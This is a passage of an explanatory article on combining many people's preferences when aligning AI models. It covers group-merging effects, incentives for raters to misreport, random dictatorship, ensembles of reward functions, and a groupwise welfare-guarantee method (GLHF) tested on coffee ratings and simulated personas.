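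Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't affect the worst-off rule, but merging groups does. Suppose groups 2 and 3 become a single group. Its average utility is 0.73 from B and 0.67 from C, so the lowest group utility is 0.73 under B and 0.50 under C. The rule now picks B instead of C, although the former members of group 3 still get only 0.2 from B. Average utility and majority votes don't depend on how the developer draws group boundaries, which is a strong argument for counting people rather than groups unless there is a specific reason to protect a group.

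Counting people still requires deciding which people to count. Raters are a sample of some population, and users may differ from them. Other people never use the model but are affected by it, such as patients waiting for kidneys that an algorithm allocates. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that who should set the weights is a question of governance, which they leave open.

### Incentives to misreport

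A stakeholder who knows the rule for combining preferences may get a better policy by lying about their own. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, among rules that pick a single winner from three or more possible winners, only dictatorship never rewards a false ranking.

Lotteries offer a way out. A random dictatorship draws one person, with chances fixed in advance, and returns that person's favourite response. A report matters only if its author is drawn, and the author then does best by having told the truth. If everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, this is the exact proportional policy. (Population-proportional alignment, which works from win rates, only limits what a group can gain by lying.)

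Gibbard showed in 1977 that, if people may have any preferences, random dictatorship is essentially the only lottery that respects unanimity and gives people no reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues find more such rules in their linear setting, where the developer can settle each two-way question by any vote in which extra support never hurts a response, including a majority vote. Among the five stakeholders, for example, a false answer to one prompt can only push the policy's answer to that prompt away from what the stakeholder wants, and it affects nothing else. Honest voting therefore does not prevent Anscombe's paradox.

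Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the expected welfare they would get under the random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer wants. The developer therefore doesn't have to store a model for each person and draw one at random.

However, they also prove that ensuring honesty can greatly reduce welfare. Whatever each person's chance of being drawn, under some preferences a random dictatorship loses almost all the welfare that a policy could have achieved. They measure welfare as the gain over choosing between two responses at random and assume that at least two people count towards it.

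Random dictatorship can do worse than a coin toss when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. Suppose 90 people prefer the first of two responses by 1 unit, and 10 people prefer the second by 10 units. Compared with a coin toss, always returning the second response means the 10 people gain a total of 50 units and the other 90 lose 45, for a net gain of 5. Random dictatorship returns the second response only 10% of the time, so the 10 people lose 40 units compared with a coin toss and the others gain 36, for a net loss of 4. A majority vote would do slightly worse, with a net loss of 5.

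Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such disaster in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare in each. In the language-model data, which covered 2,387 raters, the random dictatorship, pooled training and welfare maximisation each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removed those losses but lowered the average, mainly because a few people's minimums were hard to meet. These results rest on linear utilities fitted to each person's choices, with 15 features in the language-model data.

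Lehtinen argues that strategic voting, in which voters misreport their preferences, is beneficial if we judge voting rules by the utility of their outcomes. In the three-group population, however, group 1's false reports under the Borda rule lowered average utility from 0.77 to 0.60.

### Several policies instead of one

The best argument against treating a group as one evaluator is that many of these conflicts arise only because everyone must receive the same policy. If group 1 gets A, group 2 gets B and group 3 gets C, everyone has a utility of 1.0, whereas the best single policy reaches an average of 0.77. The five stakeholders could each have a policy that gives all three of their preferred answers. When an answer affects only the person who asked, the group may have nothing to decide.

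A developer who doesn't know the groups can train an ensemble of reward functions. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a method that learns one from anonymous comparisons. For every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer one of them should match the share of people who do. Small ensembles match these shares approximately, though three reward functions with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% can reproduce the Condorcet cycle exactly, which no single set of scores can do. The developer can train a policy on each reward function, then sample among the policies or show users several answers.

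Matching the votes doesn't guarantee that the ensemble matches the people, because populations with different first choices can cast the same pairwise votes.

Shapira and colleagues also describe a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of welfare functions. For the three groups, two policies are enough: one that always returns B, and one that returns B 41% of the time and C 59%. For each of the average, the worst-off group and both versions of the Nash product, at least one of the two policies comes within 5% of the best result. Decision-makers can then compare actual policies without first agreeing on a formula, though they still have to choose between the policies if everyone is to get the same one.

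### A welfare guarantee for every group

Nash learning's guarantee on distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility, covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to every group on a list that the developer draws up before training. Separate training, which would work for groups that don't overlap, is impractical when people belong to several groups at once, because 20 yes-or-no memberships can produce over a million combinations.

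Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), gives each group a lottery over the responses and a weight. Each training round has four steps:

1. Sample a user and note which groups the user belongs to.
2. Mix those groups' lotteries according to their weights. Draw one response from the mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the user which is better.
3. In the lottery of every group that contains the user, make the preferred response more probable and the other less probable.
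4. Raise the weight of a group if its own lottery did better in this comparison than the mixture, and lower it if it did worse.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds and gives each person the average for their own combination of groups. With high probability, no fixed lottery then beats it within group k by a margin of more than about

√( (m − 1) · (1 + τ + log(K/δ)) / (T · p_k) )

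leaving aside constants and a term that grows extremely slowly. Here m is the number of responses, K the number of groups, T the number of comparisons, p_k the group's share of the population, τ the permitted divergence from the reference policy and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Adding groups costs little, because K appears only in a logarithm. Small groups are expensive: for the same accuracy, a group of 1% needs ten times as many comparisons in total as a group of 10%.

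Because no fixed lottery beats the policy by much within a group, the proof of Nash learning's guarantee also applies to each group. As the number of comparisons grows, every group's distortion falls to at most D(η), the same bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response, and the limit on divergence allows the policy to return it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

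Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each person in the training data supplied one comparison, simulated from their ratings, and the evaluation used the ratings of people outside the training data as utilities. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which gave 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group.

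| Policy | Coffee | Artificial respondents |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One Nash-learning lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with the whole population as its only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Every response equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With one Nash-learning lottery, the worst-served group of coffee drinkers got about 78% of the welfare its own best lottery would have given it, compared with about 93% under GLHF. The uniform lottery also gave that group more welfare than Nash learning did. Compared with the uniform lottery, both methods that trained one lottery for everyone raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The uniform lottery did badly on the six answers about the sky because two were factually wrong.

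Chance is unlikely to explain GLHF's advantage over Nash learning. For coffee, the reduction was 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.25. The advantage persisted when the simulated choices were noisy. With η = 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning.

The comparison mostly shows the value of knowing group membership, because the other policies could not use it. The researchers also chose some of the groups because a separate part of the data showed that their preferences differed from the average. The studies did not train a language model or include pooled reward fitting. Brodkey and colleagues report that Oko and colleagues (2026) have since derived a better bound for a version of pooled reward fitting that uses capped rewards and pairs drawn from the reference policy. The distortion of this version grows only in proportion to η.

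GLHF also treats each group as a single evaluator. It compares each group's welfare with the welfare the group would get from the lottery that is best for it as a whole, so members who disagree with most of their group can still do badly.

### Decisions that need one answer

Some decisions can't vary with the person who asks. A hospital needs one rule for allocating kidneys, even if doctors and patients disagree. A developer needs one policy on whether to explain how to make a weapon, because the people at risk are not the ones asking. The same is true when several people share a document or when a public body answers questions about its own rules. In these cases the group has to act as one evaluator, even though its members still disagree about how it should do so.

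Group-specific policies also require knowing each person's group, both in training and in use. People may not want to disclose their religion or politics, and a system that infers them will make mistakes. Suppose that, in the three-group population, mistaken assignments are split evenly between the two wrong groups. Separate answers would still have a higher average utility than giving everyone B as long as more than 57% of assignments were correct. But a member of group 2 who wrongly received A would get a utility of 0.1 instead of the 1.0 from B.

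A policy that tells each group what it already prefers may also narrow what people see. This matters little for coffee or the length of a summary, but much more for elections or religion, where a person may need to know what others think. Letting users choose their own settings would avoid guessing what they want, but someone who chose one side would then mostly hear from that side. Showing several answers together would help, but somebody would still have to decide which answers to include and which to put first.
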